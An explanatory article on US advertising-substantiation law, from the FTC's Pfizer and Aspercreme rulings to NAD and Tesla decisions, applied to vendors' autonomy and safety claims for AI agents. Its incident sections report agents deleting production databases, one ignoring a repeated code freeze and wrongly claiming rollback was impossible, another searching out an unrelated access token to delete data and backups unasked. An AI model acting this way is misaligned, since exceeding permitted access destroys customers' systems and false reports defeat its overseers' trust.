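# Proof for claims that AI agents are autonomous, reliable and safe: what advertising law requires

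## What do vendors claim about agents that run live systems?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, whereas a chatbot mostly produces text. Software companies now sell agents that write and release code, alter databases and repair outages, and many advertise that their agents work safely, reliably and with little or no human supervision. In the United States, a seller must have adequate evidence for a factual claim before making it, a duty called substantiation. The evidence an agent vendor needs depends on what it has claimed and on what happens to customers if the claim is wrong.

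### What agents do in a production system

A production system is the live software and data that a business and its customers depend on, such as a car rental firm's booking records. Developers normally test changes on separate copies, including a full rehearsal copy called "staging". A mistake that might take a developer an afternoon to fix in staging can stop the business if it happens in production.

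Coding agents affect live systems through the code they write. *Devin is the AI software engineer*, Cognition's product page for its coding agent Devin, describes the usual sequence as of September 2026. A user describes a bug or a new feature, and the agent plans the work, writes the code, runs the program and tests the change on its own machine. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that a person can review before it joins the main code. Deployment comes last, when the new version replaces the one customers are using. Some vendors want agents to take over deployment too. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes its goal as "self-driving codebases", where agents merge the changes, manage their release and monitor the live system.

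An agent changes a database more directly, by writing a command, such as one to add a column to a table or delete old rows, and sending it with a password, access token or other credential. The database executes the command if the credential is valid and carries the necessary permission, no matter who or what sent it.

Operations agents respond to incidents, when a live service breaks or slows down. The start-up Resolve AI sells one, and its online guide *What is an AI SRE?* (as of April 2026) works through an example. An SRE, or site reliability engineer, keeps live services running. In the example, an alert fires because the slowest requests to a payment service now take 1.8 seconds, up from 120 milliseconds. The agent matches the slowdown to a recent release, finds 96% of the database's connections in use, traces the load to one new query and recommends undoing the release or changing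 a setting. The engineer on call reads the summary, approves the rollback (a return to the earlier version) and goes back to bed. Resolve AI says the whole episode takes under 10 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for a human investigation alone.

### What the product pages promise

Vendors make claims about how much an agent does without people (autonomy), how often or how consistently it does the job correctly (reliability), whether it does harm (safety), and whose work it takes over (labour replacement). They often make several of these claims in one sentence.

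In a guide, Resolve AI defines its product category as an agent that "detects, investigates, and resolves production incidents without human intervention". However, the guide's worked example ends with a human approving the fix, and it recommends that customers begin with human approval and loosen it gradually. As of May 2026, Cursor's product page *The next level of autonomy* included the phrase "Works independently". Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has softened its claim. In December 2025 AWS (2025) introduced its DevOps Agent as one that "resolves and proactively prevents incidents", and in its launch post AWS called the product an "always-on, autonomous on-call engineer". The documentation that AWS (2026) published in July still used the stronger wording. By 4 December 2026 AWS had renamed the product Ops Agent, and its page promised an agent that "helps investigate and resolve incidents",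 with customers approving actions before they run. The change matters to a company deciding whether it still needs someone on call overnight.

Vendors tend to express reliability as repair speeds or as totals of incidents handled and hours saved. Resolve AI advertises a cut in repair time of "up to 80%" in one paragraph and "over 70%" in the next. As of September 2026, Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* page advertises "consistent, expert-level diagnostics at scale" from its agent for the Azure cloud. When Microsoft put the agent on general sale, it reported that more than 1,300 agents inside the company had mitigated over 35,000 incidents and saved over 20,000 engineering hours. That much use is some evidence of reliability, but a success rate would also require the number of incidents the agents attempted and the number they made worse. AWS relies on customer stories, such as one in which Western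 Governors University fixed a disruption in 28 minutes. The university estimated that this would have taken two hours without the agent. The product pages of AWS, Microsoft and Cognition give no figure for how often the agent fails.

Microsoft advertises that its agent "executes safe mitigations within guardrails", and AWS that its agent "checks that each action is safe to apply before it runs". Resolve AI asks whether it is safe to give such an agent access to production and answers "Yes, when built with proper safeguards". The safeguards are usually limits on autonomy. In August 2025 Microsoft wrote "Read-only permissions + approvals = safe by default". This is plausible, since an agent that can only read, and must ask before doing anything else, is unlikely to break things, but such an agent also cannot repair an outage alone. Microsoft's current page offers settings that run up to "fully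 automated responses", and a buyer who reads the safety and autonomy claims together could easily assume that both hold for the same setting.

Technical documentation is often more guarded than the sales pages. As of August 2026, Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* warns customers: "You can't rely on LLMs to always make safe decisions" (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI inside these agents). Elsewhere in its documentation, Cursor describes the settings that let an agent run commands without asking as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

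Claims that agents can replace workers are the most loosely worded. Cognition calls Devin "the AI software engineer" and says it "works while you sleep". As of September 2026, the marketplace section of Anthropic's *AI Coding Platform* page includes a listing for the app builder Base44, which says that organizations' teams can build and run internal apps with "no developer required". Anthropic states on the same page that it does not warrant providers' descriptions. In November 2025, Microsoft pitched its operations agent as a way to automate customer support as well as incident response. Resolve AI denies that its agent will replace human engineers but claims that junior engineers with the agent "perform like seniors".

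### When agents damaged customers' live systems

Agents have also caused trouble in AI companies' own tests, but the cases most relevant to advertising are those where a customer relied on the product.

The best-known example dates from July 2025. Replit, which sells a service for "vibe coding" (building software by describing it in ordinary language), billed itself as "The safest place for vibe coding", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app there. The agent then deleted the app's production database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, by SaaStr's account. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and repeated it eleven times in capitals. The agent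 also wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

The deletion happened partly because Replit kept a single database for both development and live use, so an agent working on the app could reach the live records, and only a written instruction protected them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible", as Fortune (2025) reported. He announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. He also offered a refund, according to SFist (2025). The loss was small, because the app was days old and the data was recovered. But separate databases are a standard engineering precaution, which a customer might have expected from a service advertised as the safest of its kind. Replit has since gone further, and by May 2026 its documentation described an agent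 that reads production data only through a read-only copy. In its statement of shared responsibilities, as of June 2026, Replit also tells customers that when the agent proposes a sensitive action, "the human-in-the-loop step is yours".

The best-documented case of 2026 did more harm. PocketOS makes the software with which car rental firms manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, reconstructed the steps:

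1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when a credential failed to match.
2. It searched for another credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses.
3. The token in fact carried full authority over the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider.
4. The agent used it to send Railway a command deleting a storage volume. The volume held the production data, and the customer's backups went with it.

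Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Crane had written safety rules into the project's configuration. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation advertises "Destructive Guardrails" against commands "that could alter or destroy production environments". The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of these customers. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment histories and emails.

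Railway's response, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, corrects Crane's account on some points. Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite and recovered the data. It also offered narrower tokens than the one PocketOS had used, though Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Deletions made through the dashboard had always been reversible for 48 hours, but those made through the programming interface, which agents use, had been immediate. Railway now delays those as well. The gap was known inside the company, since a Railway employee explained it in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* to a customer who had lost a database on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did.

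Abdelwahab's post also makes new safety claims. It says Railway's own agent has "comprehensive safety mechanisms built in" and holds every destructive operation for the user's review. It also says that with Railway's recommended connection for outside agents, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That same spring a customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that Railway's built-in agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database and the disk beneath it. This is one user's complaint on a forum, but it concerns behaviour that the post rules out.

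Newer models have not ended such accidents. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) described an agent that had reportedly erased the final cut of a Swedish reality series. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage. The cases establish that these accidents happen, but nobody can calculate from them how often a given product causes one without knowing how many agents were running.

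### Why buyers cannot easily check

A careful buyer would try the agent first, and vendors encourage it. Microsoft offers a 30-day trial. Resolve AI admits that "the gap between marketing claims and production reality can be wide" and advises customers to test on real incidents rather than demonstrations. Such tests help show whether an agent is useful, but they are much less likely to reveal rare disasters. Suppose a company has 50 incidents during its trial month. An agent that fails once in 1,000 incidents will almost certainly handle all 50 without a failure, and an agent that fails once in 100 will do so more often than not. Repeating a task that went well does not rule out a later failure either, because, as Cursor's documentation explains, a language model can produce different outputs for the same input.

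The most serious failures are also hard for buyers to test for. Testing an agent on the live system risks causing the loss the buyer wants to rule out, and a copy may not reproduce the conditions that lead to it. PocketOS lost its data through a forgotten token, a permission wider than its owner knew and a deletion command with no delay. No vendor's demonstration would have included that combination, and Crane could have learned little about it from another customer's good experience. Vendors are much better placed to find such failures because they can run thousands of trials on purpose-built systems and, if customers agree, pool records from many deployments.

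An invented advertisement might read, "Our agent resolves 99.9% of production incidents safely, with no human in the loop." Resolve AI's definition comes close, lacking only the percentage and the word "safely". The invented advertisement claims reliability, safety and autonomy, and suggests that the buyer can do without an engineer on call. It doesn't specify whether an incident that returns an hour after the fix counts as resolved, or how serious the one failure in 1,000 might be. That failure could be an alert that the agent could not explain, or a deleted database.

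Several US bodies police claims like this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive commercial practices and requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for factual claims before they make them. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees what companies tell investors. Competitors can sue over false advertising or complain to the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, which issues recommendations.

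## What must an advertiser have in hand before it makes a claim?

The FTC's power over advertising comes mainly from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but doesn't mention evidence. The FTC established in its own decisions, most importantly a 1972 case about a sunburn remedy, that advertisers must have evidence for their claims. It explained the rules in policy statements in 1983 and 1984.

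### What makes an advertisement deceptive

The FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (1983) lists three elements that every deception case needs. The first is a statement, omission or practice by the seller that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually misled.

The message must also be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a seller aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would read it. For example, it would take doctors' training into account when judging a drug advertisement written for them. Presumably it would read an advertisement for an incident-response agent as a software manager would. When reasonable people can take different meanings from an advertisement, the seller is liable if one of those meanings is false.

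Finally, the message must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes a claim is material if the seller states it expressly or if it concerns safety or a product's central characteristics.

Two commissioners dissented from the statement, but an outline of advertising law from the advertisers' association ANA (2025) still gives it as the framework for deception cases. In a footnote to the statement, the FTC added that advertising without a reasonable basis is also deceptive, which had already been the rule for eleven years.

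### How the duty arose

For much of its history the FTC was a weak protector of consumers. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal, describes how courts at first let the agency act only when a practice hurt a competitor. In 1931 the Supreme Court found no violation in the marketing of an "anti-fat remedy" that people could not safely take without medical supervision, because the FTC had not shown that any competitor suffered. Congress extended the FTC Act to protect consumers in 1938, but enforcement stayed slow. The FTC spent fifteen years pursuing the makers of Geritol, who advertised it as a cure for fatigue. Advertising campaigns were usually over before an order took effect, and in 1969 two outside reports, one by an American Bar Association commission, harshly criticized the agency.

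In the summer of 1971 the FTC began to demand evidence from major advertisers before anyone had proved their claims false. It sent near-identical demands in "rounds", either to many firms in one industry or to firms in different industries that made the same kind of claim, and it publicised the inquiries.

The Pfizer decision of July 1972 made the legal basis for these demands much clearer. Pfizer had claimed in a television advertisement that its sunburn remedy, Un-Burn, "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". FTC staff complained that Pfizer had no well-controlled scientific studies to support these claims. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, Pfizer had tested Un-Burn's safety on animals and people, but before the campaign it had not tested whether the product relieved pain in people. It had injected guinea pigs with benzocaine, an ingredient of Un-Burn, and could point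 to at least fifty years of doctors using benzocaine and menthol on sunburn.

The FTC held that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and that an advertiser without one breaks the law even if the claim is true. It did not accept its staff's view that only well-controlled studies would do. For some products, it thought, a review of the medical literature or the informed judgement of experts might be enough.

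The FTC and an appeals court had hinted at such a duty before. In a 1963 case about a swimming aid that supposedly made its wearer "unsinkable", the FTC suggested that a seller should make reasonable inquiries before making a claim that could endanger someone if false. In 1970 an appeals court upheld an order forbidding an eyeglass seller to advertise "discount prices" without first surveying prices in its area. The Pfizer decision made this duty a general rule, covering even claims where the buyer stands to lose only money.

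### Why the seller must do the testing

The FTC reasoned in Pfizer that a buyer should not have to take an "economic gamble" on whether a product will perform. As Armstrong summarises the argument in *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*, buyers usually know less than the maker about how reliable a product is, and it costs society far less for the maker to check a claim than for every buyer to try. An unsupported claim is also unfair to competitors, who may lose customers because of it even if their price, service or quality is better. The cost argument applies well to AI agents, since vendors can test them far more thoroughly than any one customer can.

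Cas Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, recalls that it shifted the burden of proof in false advertising cases "in a major and lasting way". This is true in practice, but formally the FTC still has to prove its case. The opinion allowed the FTC to do so by proving that the seller lacked evidence.

The main objection at the time was that Congress had intended an advertisement's legality to depend on whether it was true, while Pfizer made it depend on whether the advertiser had a reasonable basis for the claim beforehand. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* quotes Senator Wheeler, who helped write the 1938 law, as saying that the FTC could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who advertised his rayon as the best in the world if he honestly thought so. Wheeler expected the FTC to pursue statements that could be proved true or false, and to leave differences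 of opinion alone.

The FTC later moved the duty to a different footing, which partly answers the objection. In Pfizer it had called unsupported claims unfair. In its Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation, the FTC (1984) treated them as deceptive as well, on the following reasoning:

1. A seller who makes an objective claim (one that evidence could show to be true or false) also tells the buyer, expressly or by implication, that it has a reasonable basis for the claim.
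2. Buyers care about this, because they would rely less on the claim if they knew that the seller had no such basis.
3. A seller without a reasonable basis has therefore misled them about something material, even if the product happens to work.

Liability again depends on an untrue statement, but here the statement is about the seller's evidence. The argument depends on what buyers actually infer. The FTC assumes that they expect a claim to have a reasonable basis unless evidence shows otherwise. That assumption seems safe for a figure such as 99.9%, since a reader would suppose that somebody had measured it.

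### Proving a claim false and proving it unsupported

In its Thompson Medical opinion, which concerned advertising for the arthritis cream Aspercreme, the FTC (1984) explained two theories of liability. It can show that an advertisement is likely to mislead by proving either that the message is false or that the advertiser had no reasonable basis for saying it was true. If a brand of orange juice claims to be more nutritious than its rivals, for example, the FTC can present its own evidence on nutrition or show that the seller's evidence falls short. The second theory applies only to objective claims.

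Thompson's advertising implied that Aspercreme contained aspirin. The FTC charged that this was false and proved it easily, since the active ingredient was a different chemical. Thompson also claimed that the cream relieved arthritis pain. The FTC charged only that this claim was unsupported, and admitted in a footnote that it would have had difficulty concluding that anyone had proved the ingredient ineffective. Pain relief mattered most to buyers, and the FTC would probably have lost on that claim if it had needed to prove it false. It won by establishing how much evidence the claim required and showing that Thompson did not have it.

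The FTC would face the same choice with the invented advertisement for an agent that "resolves 99.9% of production incidents safely". To prove the figure false, the FTC would need a good estimate of the agent's real success rate, which might take thousands of incidents. To prove it unsupported, the FTC would need the vendor's own records and an expert who could explain why they were inadequate. A seller can lose on the second theory even if its claim is true, but the FTC thought this typically unlikely.

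### How much evidence is enough

When an advertisement doesn't indicate how much evidence supports it, the FTC decides what counts as a reasonable basis by weighing six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors. The FTC's substantiation statement lists them as the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think is reasonable. The consequences of a false claim can raise the amount of evidence required, while the benefits of a true claim and the cost of the evidence can limit it, because a standard that is too expensive to meet would keep useful and true information from buyers.

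The Aspercreme opinion shows how the required level of proof rises. Aspercreme was a drug, and the FTC had generally wanted scientific tests for claims about health or safety. It had also wanted them for any product when a claim gave specific facts or figures, such as a battery additive's promise of a "quick start" at 40 degrees below zero, or when buyers could not easily check the claim themselves. The FTC found that buyers could not easily check Aspercreme's claim because arthritis pain comes and goes, the expectation of relief can feel like relief, and rubbing a sore joint is soothing whatever is in the cream. It did not regard Aspercreme's promise of relief in "seconds" as a specific figure. A claim about "99.9% of production incidents" is much closer to the battery additive's, and buyers cannot easily check it either.

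Witnesses estimated that a well-controlled clinical trial would cost $10,000 to $15,000, so two would cost at most about $30,000, or roughly half of one per cent of a year's sales. More than 18 million Americans had arthritis, and the FTC concluded that this cost would not deter anyone from developing or advertising a remedy that worked.

The judge who first heard the case thought a false claim would harm people's health because the cream would be ineffective. The FTC considered that risk uncertain and probably minimal for minor pain, if people followed the label and saw a doctor when the pain persisted. It relied instead on financial harm, since people who could not tell whether the cream worked would keep buying it. Evidently, an advertiser can need strong evidence for its claims even when the product isn't dangerous.

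Medical experts and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, generally wanted at least two well-controlled clinical trials before accepting that a painkiller worked. Thompson pointed out that an FDA panel had approved three remedies, of more than forty it reviewed, without two trials. The FTC treated those three as exceptions. Thompson also said that it had three double-blind studies of its own (in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug). The FTC found at least one serious flaw in each study and required two well-controlled trials.

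Thompson appealed and lost. Judge Mikva (1986), in *Thompson Medical Company, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*, noted that the FTC had apparently never before demanded clinical trials for a claim that did not itself mention proof. A year before the Aspercreme decision, the FTC's *In the Matter of Sterling Drug, Inc., et al* (1983) had required the maker of Bayer aspirin to have two clinical tests to advertise that a painkiller was "proven" superior, but only a reasonable basis to claim that it was superior. The appeals court accepted the higher requirement for Aspercreme because the FTC had carefully applied the relevant factors to the facts. It also rejected the complaint that the order would destroy Thompson's business, since Thompson could still sell the cream as long as it did not mislead people about it.

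The six factors have no assigned weights, which is a weakness. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* argued in 1973 that an advertiser could apply them conscientiously and the FTC could follow the same procedure and reach the opposite result. The criticism has some force. In the Aspercreme case, the FTC could get a definite number of trials from experts because medicine already had a settled standard. In a newer field where experts have not agreed on how to test a product, both the seller and the FTC have much less guidance.

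### Claims that mention their own evidence

An advertiser can also set the required level of evidence itself. If it says "tests prove" or "studies show", the FTC expects it to have at least the evidence it advertises. Lawyers call this an establishment claim, because the seller claims that the fact has been established. Two Aspercreme advertisements described how a leading arthritis specialist had tested the cream on his own patients, and a third called its active ingredient "clinically proven". For these three, the FTC did not need the six factors and asked instead what the medical community would accept as proof. It found that Thompson's tests fell short and concluded that the claim to have proof was false.

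The same approach applies outside medicine. In an FTC example, a seller who says it has field-tested a flower in hot, dry weather might need field tests that meet recognised horticultural standards. A claim that surveys show people prefer one orange juice might need a proper survey.

An advertisement can imply this kind of support without words. Some of Thompson's other advertisements used scientific-looking models and line drawings of the body, which some viewers might have taken as a sign of medical testing and others as visual aids. The FTC had no research into how consumers understood these images, so it declined to decide whether they implied medical testing.

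### "Competent and reliable scientific evidence"

When the FTC wins or settles a case, the order often specifies what evidence the company must have before making similar claims again. Orders commonly call this "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Most importantly, qualified people must produce the evidence using a method that experts in the field accept. Thompson's order was unusually precise. It required at least two adequate and well-controlled, double-blind clinical studies with acceptable designs, conducted independently by different people with suitable training and experience.

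The FTC had reason to be precise. Mikva recounts that a court had struck down part of an earlier order against American Home Products, the maker of Anacin, because the phrase "competent and reliable" was too vague on its own, especially in an order that covered so many kinds of products. Another court upheld similar wording in an order against Bristol-Myers that covered fewer products. A company can be penalized for violating an order, so it needs to know what the order requires, and "two independent, double-blind trials" is a much clearer standard than "competent and reliable."

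### Evidence has to come first

A seller must have its evidence before the advertisement appears, and must rely on it. A company that advertises first and tests later has broken the law even if the tests support its claim. The rule also applies to advertising agencies. Thompson's agency, Ogilvy & Mather, settled the FTC's charges before the Aspercreme case was decided.

The FTC sometimes considers later evidence because it ultimately wants advertising to be true. Its substantiation statement limits this to three situations. The first is deciding whether to bring a case. If later evidence proves the claim true, a complaint is often a poor use of the agency's resources, although the FTC will not wait for a company to create that evidence. The second is judging the evidence the company had at the start. Later evidence might show that an apparent gap in an old study made no practical difference,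 but it can't replace a study that did not exist. The third is writing an order after the FTC has found a violation. Later evidence that the claim is probably true may persuade the agency to make the order narrower.

All three uses are at the FTC's discretion, so a seller cannot count on any of them. These limits apply only when the charge is that the advertiser lacked support for the claim. If the charge is that the claim is false, both sides can use evidence from any date.

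By 1984 the FTC had also given up the industry-wide rounds that began the programme. It concluded that they had been costly for the companies and the agency, and had produced "little or no law enforcement benefit" compared with investigating firms one at a time. It now asks individual companies for their evidence in private, by informal letter or, if necessary, formal demand. The FTC said that these investigations would rarely become public before they were complete, since the public could contribute little on what was in a company's files. A seller must hold evidence but need not publish it, so a customer who wants to know what evidence supports an agent's success rate will usually have to ask the vendor.

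## Which statements about an agent need proof?

Vendors need evidence only for objective claims, so a vendor can call its agent "amazing" without testing anything. But it may also need proof of claims it never stated, because the FTC holds advertisers to what reasonable buyers infer from an advertisement. Anyone judging a vendor's evidence therefore first has to work out what the advertisement states and implies.

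### Claims, puffery and implied messages

Puffery is vague praise that no reasonable buyer would take as a statement of fact. In its 1983 statement on deception, the FTC said it would generally ignore obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. As an example of an exaggeration that consumers do take seriously, it cited a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle". The FTC rejected the seller's defense that the phrase was puffery, because the phrase lent credence to other inflated claims in the same advertising.

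One simple test of whether a statement needs proof is whether an experiment or record could prove it wrong and a buyer would care about the result. A customer's incident logs could easily refute "cuts repair time by 80%", but nothing could refute "a joy to work with". Words such as "safe", "reliable" and "autonomous" are harder to classify because they have no unit of measurement, yet most people who buy a "safe" product expect something fairly definite from it.

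An implied claim is a message that reasonable buyers take from an advertisement that does not state it. To find one, the FTC reads the whole advertisement, including its pictures and how its phrases are placed together. This is often enough to settle the meaning. If not, the FTC looks for outside evidence, such as a consumer survey or an expert's opinion on how people read advertising. A message can count as an implied claim even if most readers did not take it from the advertisement, as in the FTC's case against the tyre maker Firestone.

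### Firestone's "Safe Tire"

From Christmas Day 1967 until May 1968, Firestone ran advertisements headed "The Safe Tire". *Firestone Tire Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973), the ruling on the campaign by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, reproduces the text. Firestone promised that buyers would "get a safe tire" however little they paid. It said skilled craftsmen built the tyres one by one, inspectors personally checked them, and every new design passed tests "far exceeding any driving condition you'll ever encounter".

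Firestone and the FTC agreed that even the best manufacturing and inspection methods known to the industry could not ensure that every tyre was free from defects. They also agreed that Firestone had taken due care and done its best to use those methods. The case was therefore only about the advertisement.

The FTC objected to two claims. It understood the unqualified word "safe" as an assurance that no tyre had a defect, which Firestone admitted was false. It also found an implied claim that the tyres were safe in all conditions of use, because Firestone had called the tyre safe without mentioning any limit and had described tests harsher than any real driving. A tyre's safety depends on its air pressure, the weight of the car and how worn it is.

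Firestone replied that the advertisement only assured people that it had done everything "humanly and technically possible". A large majority in its own survey thought the advertisement meant something less than absolute safety, which gave this reply some support. However, 15.3% of a scientifically selected sample of tyre buyers thought that every Firestone tyre was absolutely safe however people used it, or absolutely free from defects. The court wrote that it would be hard to overturn the FTC's finding if the advertisement had misled "15% (or 10%)" of buyers. It agreed that the advertisement contained "some puffing", but upheld the finding and the order.

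The order banned the phrase "The Safe Tire" and anything similar. Firestone could no longer suggest that every buyer was assured of a defect-free tyre or that its tyres were safe in all conditions, or misrepresent its inspections. Near any safety claim, it had to disclose clearly that conditions of use such as inflation pressure, vehicle weight and wear affect the safety of any tyre.

The 15.3% figure should not be treated as a legal threshold. The ruling mentions no control group, and some people would probably call any new tyre "absolutely safe" whatever the advertisement said. The court also had to accept the FTC's factual findings if evidence supported them, so it did not decide for itself what the advertisement meant. Still, the ruling shows that a seller can lose a case over how a minority of people understand an advertisement, and that careful manufacturing does not excuse an absolute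 claim.

Vendors of AI agents cannot rule out errors, as Cursor admits in its documentation. An agent's safety also depends on conditions of use, such as which permissions the customer grants it and whether it can reach the backups. A vendor that advertises a "safe" agent without mentioning any of this is in much the same position as Firestone. Common knowledge that software fails does not seem to distinguish the two cases, since people in 1967 presumably also knew that tyres burst.

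### Common phrases in agent advertising

"Fully autonomous" is an objective claim because a vendor can count how many tasks its agent finishes without anyone approving, correcting or completing the work. "Fully" suggests that the agent finishes every task this way. If the agent asks for permission before each risky step, the claim is false for those steps, even if asking is a sensible precaution.

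A vendor may call an agent "production-ready" to mean only that it has left its trial phase and is on general sale, but a customer is more likely to think that it is fit to work on live systems without doing serious damage. Because the vendor is responsible for any reasonable reading that is false, it would need evidence for the customer's meaning as well as its own.

"Enterprise-grade" is closer to puffery, because no common test separates an enterprise-grade agent from an ordinary one. But next to a list of security features, the phrase may suggest that the product has the access controls and activity logs that large companies normally require. The vendor should then be able to show that they exist and work.

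"Works like a senior engineer" is the hardest of these phrases to classify. A vendor could test it by giving the same incidents to its agent and to several senior engineers, but some readers will see only a flattering comparison. If the page also mentions repair times or saved salaries, a buyer would reasonably conclude that someone had run such a test. Resolve AI's statement that junior engineers with its agent "perform like seniors" is easier to classify, because it describes a measurable effect on people's work.

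A vendor that advertises a benchmark score usually makes a narrow claim and implies a broader one. Suppose it says its agent solved 92% of the problems in a public coding benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a set way of marking them. This is an establishment claim, so the vendor needs at least the test result it mentions. The result should come from the product on sale, since a special version with more time or more attempts might do better. If the score appears under a headline about trusting the agent with production systems, buyers may also infer that it will do about as well on their own. The benchmark may provide little evidence for this, because failing a benchmark task has none of the consequences of failing on a live system, such as deleted records.

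### How NAD has read AI advertising

The National Advertising Division (NAD), which can only recommend changes, has judged the wording of several AI advertisements. It opened each of its AI inquiries itself, without a competitor's challenge, according to the National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026). The advertising lawyer Gonzalo Mon describes five examples in *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*.

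When Apple launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024, it advertised its Apple Intelligence features as "available now". Several were not, including a link between ChatGPT and the voice assistant Siri. Apple pointed to a note at the bottom of the page saying that some features would arrive in later software updates. NAD replied that an advertiser needs support for an "available now" claim when making it, and should state any limit on availability in the main claim. It accepted a later version with a prominent notice directly under each forthcoming Siri feature saying that the feature would come with an update. Buyers also sued, and in May 2026 they asked a court to approve a $250 million settlement.

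The timing rule matters for agents because vendors often describe their current and future products together. Cursor calls "self-driving codebases" its goal, so readers can tell that it has not achieved them yet. A vendor that wrote "our agent runs your releases" would be claiming that its agent does so now.

Two of the decisions concerned claims that left out a product's limits. The maker of a smart refrigerator advertised that it "automatically recognizes" food, so that owners "always know" what is inside. Mon explains that the refrigerator recognized 37 items, and only when they were in the main compartment and either unpackaged or in clear containers. The company agreed to drop the claims. A claim that an agent "resolves production incidents" would have the same problem if the agent could handle only a few dozen familiar faults.

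Microsoft had advertised that its assistant Copilot worked "seamlessly" across a user's data. NAD thought that this word, though it sounds like puffery, and other wording about a feature called Business Chat conveyed a specific claim that actions across different applications would be continuous and need fewer manual steps. Mon writes that this was often true, but that users had to take extra steps in Business Chat to get the results that Copilot gave inside a particular Office application. NAD recommended that Microsoft disclose the limitations that mattered to buyers, but did not ask it to disclose the others. For an operations agent, the most obvious manual steps are the approvals it needs from an engineer, which matter a great deal to anyone buying it to cover the night shift.

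NAD's December 2025 decision on a baby monitor sold by Horizon Brands is the closest to a ruling on an agent safety claim. The company said the monitor used AI to detect laughing, crying and movement, "ensuring their safety by alerting you instantly", so that parents could "rest easy". It could show that the device used AI, but the National Law Review reports that internal tests found only about 89% accuracy for laughter and 78% for crying, and that the monitor worked only at certain distances and with the baby in the frame. NAD was also dissatisfied with the tests because they used limited samples and had no documented method.

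Horizon offered to explain the limits of its laughing and crying detection in a disclosure. NAD thought this would help but would not be enough. *NAD Examines AI Claims*, a note from Mon's law firm, Kelley Drye, suggests that NAD wanted the limits in the claim itself or closer to it. NAD also told Horizon to drop the language about ensuring safety, since the monitor could only give parents information to act on. Cognition's line that Devin "works while you sleep" raises a similar issue, because a buyer might conclude that nobody needs to watch the agent, though the line could mean only that it runs overnight.

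A vendor also makes claims when it publishes a recorded demonstration. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model appeared to respond to speech and live video in real time. Google had actually used still images and typed prompts, shortened the answers and cut the delays. A brief caption read "sequences shortened throughout", but NAD suggested that the caption did not stop viewers from thinking Gemini could do what they saw. Google removed the video from its public listings. A film of an agent repairing an outage proves only that the agent succeeded once, even if the film is unedited. The vendor should disclose any cuts, any hints from an engineer and any failed attempts before the successful one.

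### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

A product's name can be an autonomy claim too. Tesla sold driver-assistance features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although the systems need the driver's constant attention, as heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* explains. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading the public. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) also quotes Tesla's marketing, which said the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

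After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found both names misleading, and the DMV adopted that finding on 16 December. The judge found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, an article sharply critical of the company. The judge found "Autopilot" more ambiguous but still unlawful, even though it could have an innocent meaning, and placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through ambiguity.

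Tesla's main defence is that it warned people. It wrote in a court filing that every buyer and user of these features had seen "clear and repeated statements" that the cars were not autonomous, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). This is a serious argument, because people take longer to buy a car than to buy orange juice, and a driver who has to supervise the system quickly learns its limits. But the warnings had to counter the impression given by the product's name, which appeared everywhere the product did, and they were hard to reconcile with the statement that the driver need not do anything.

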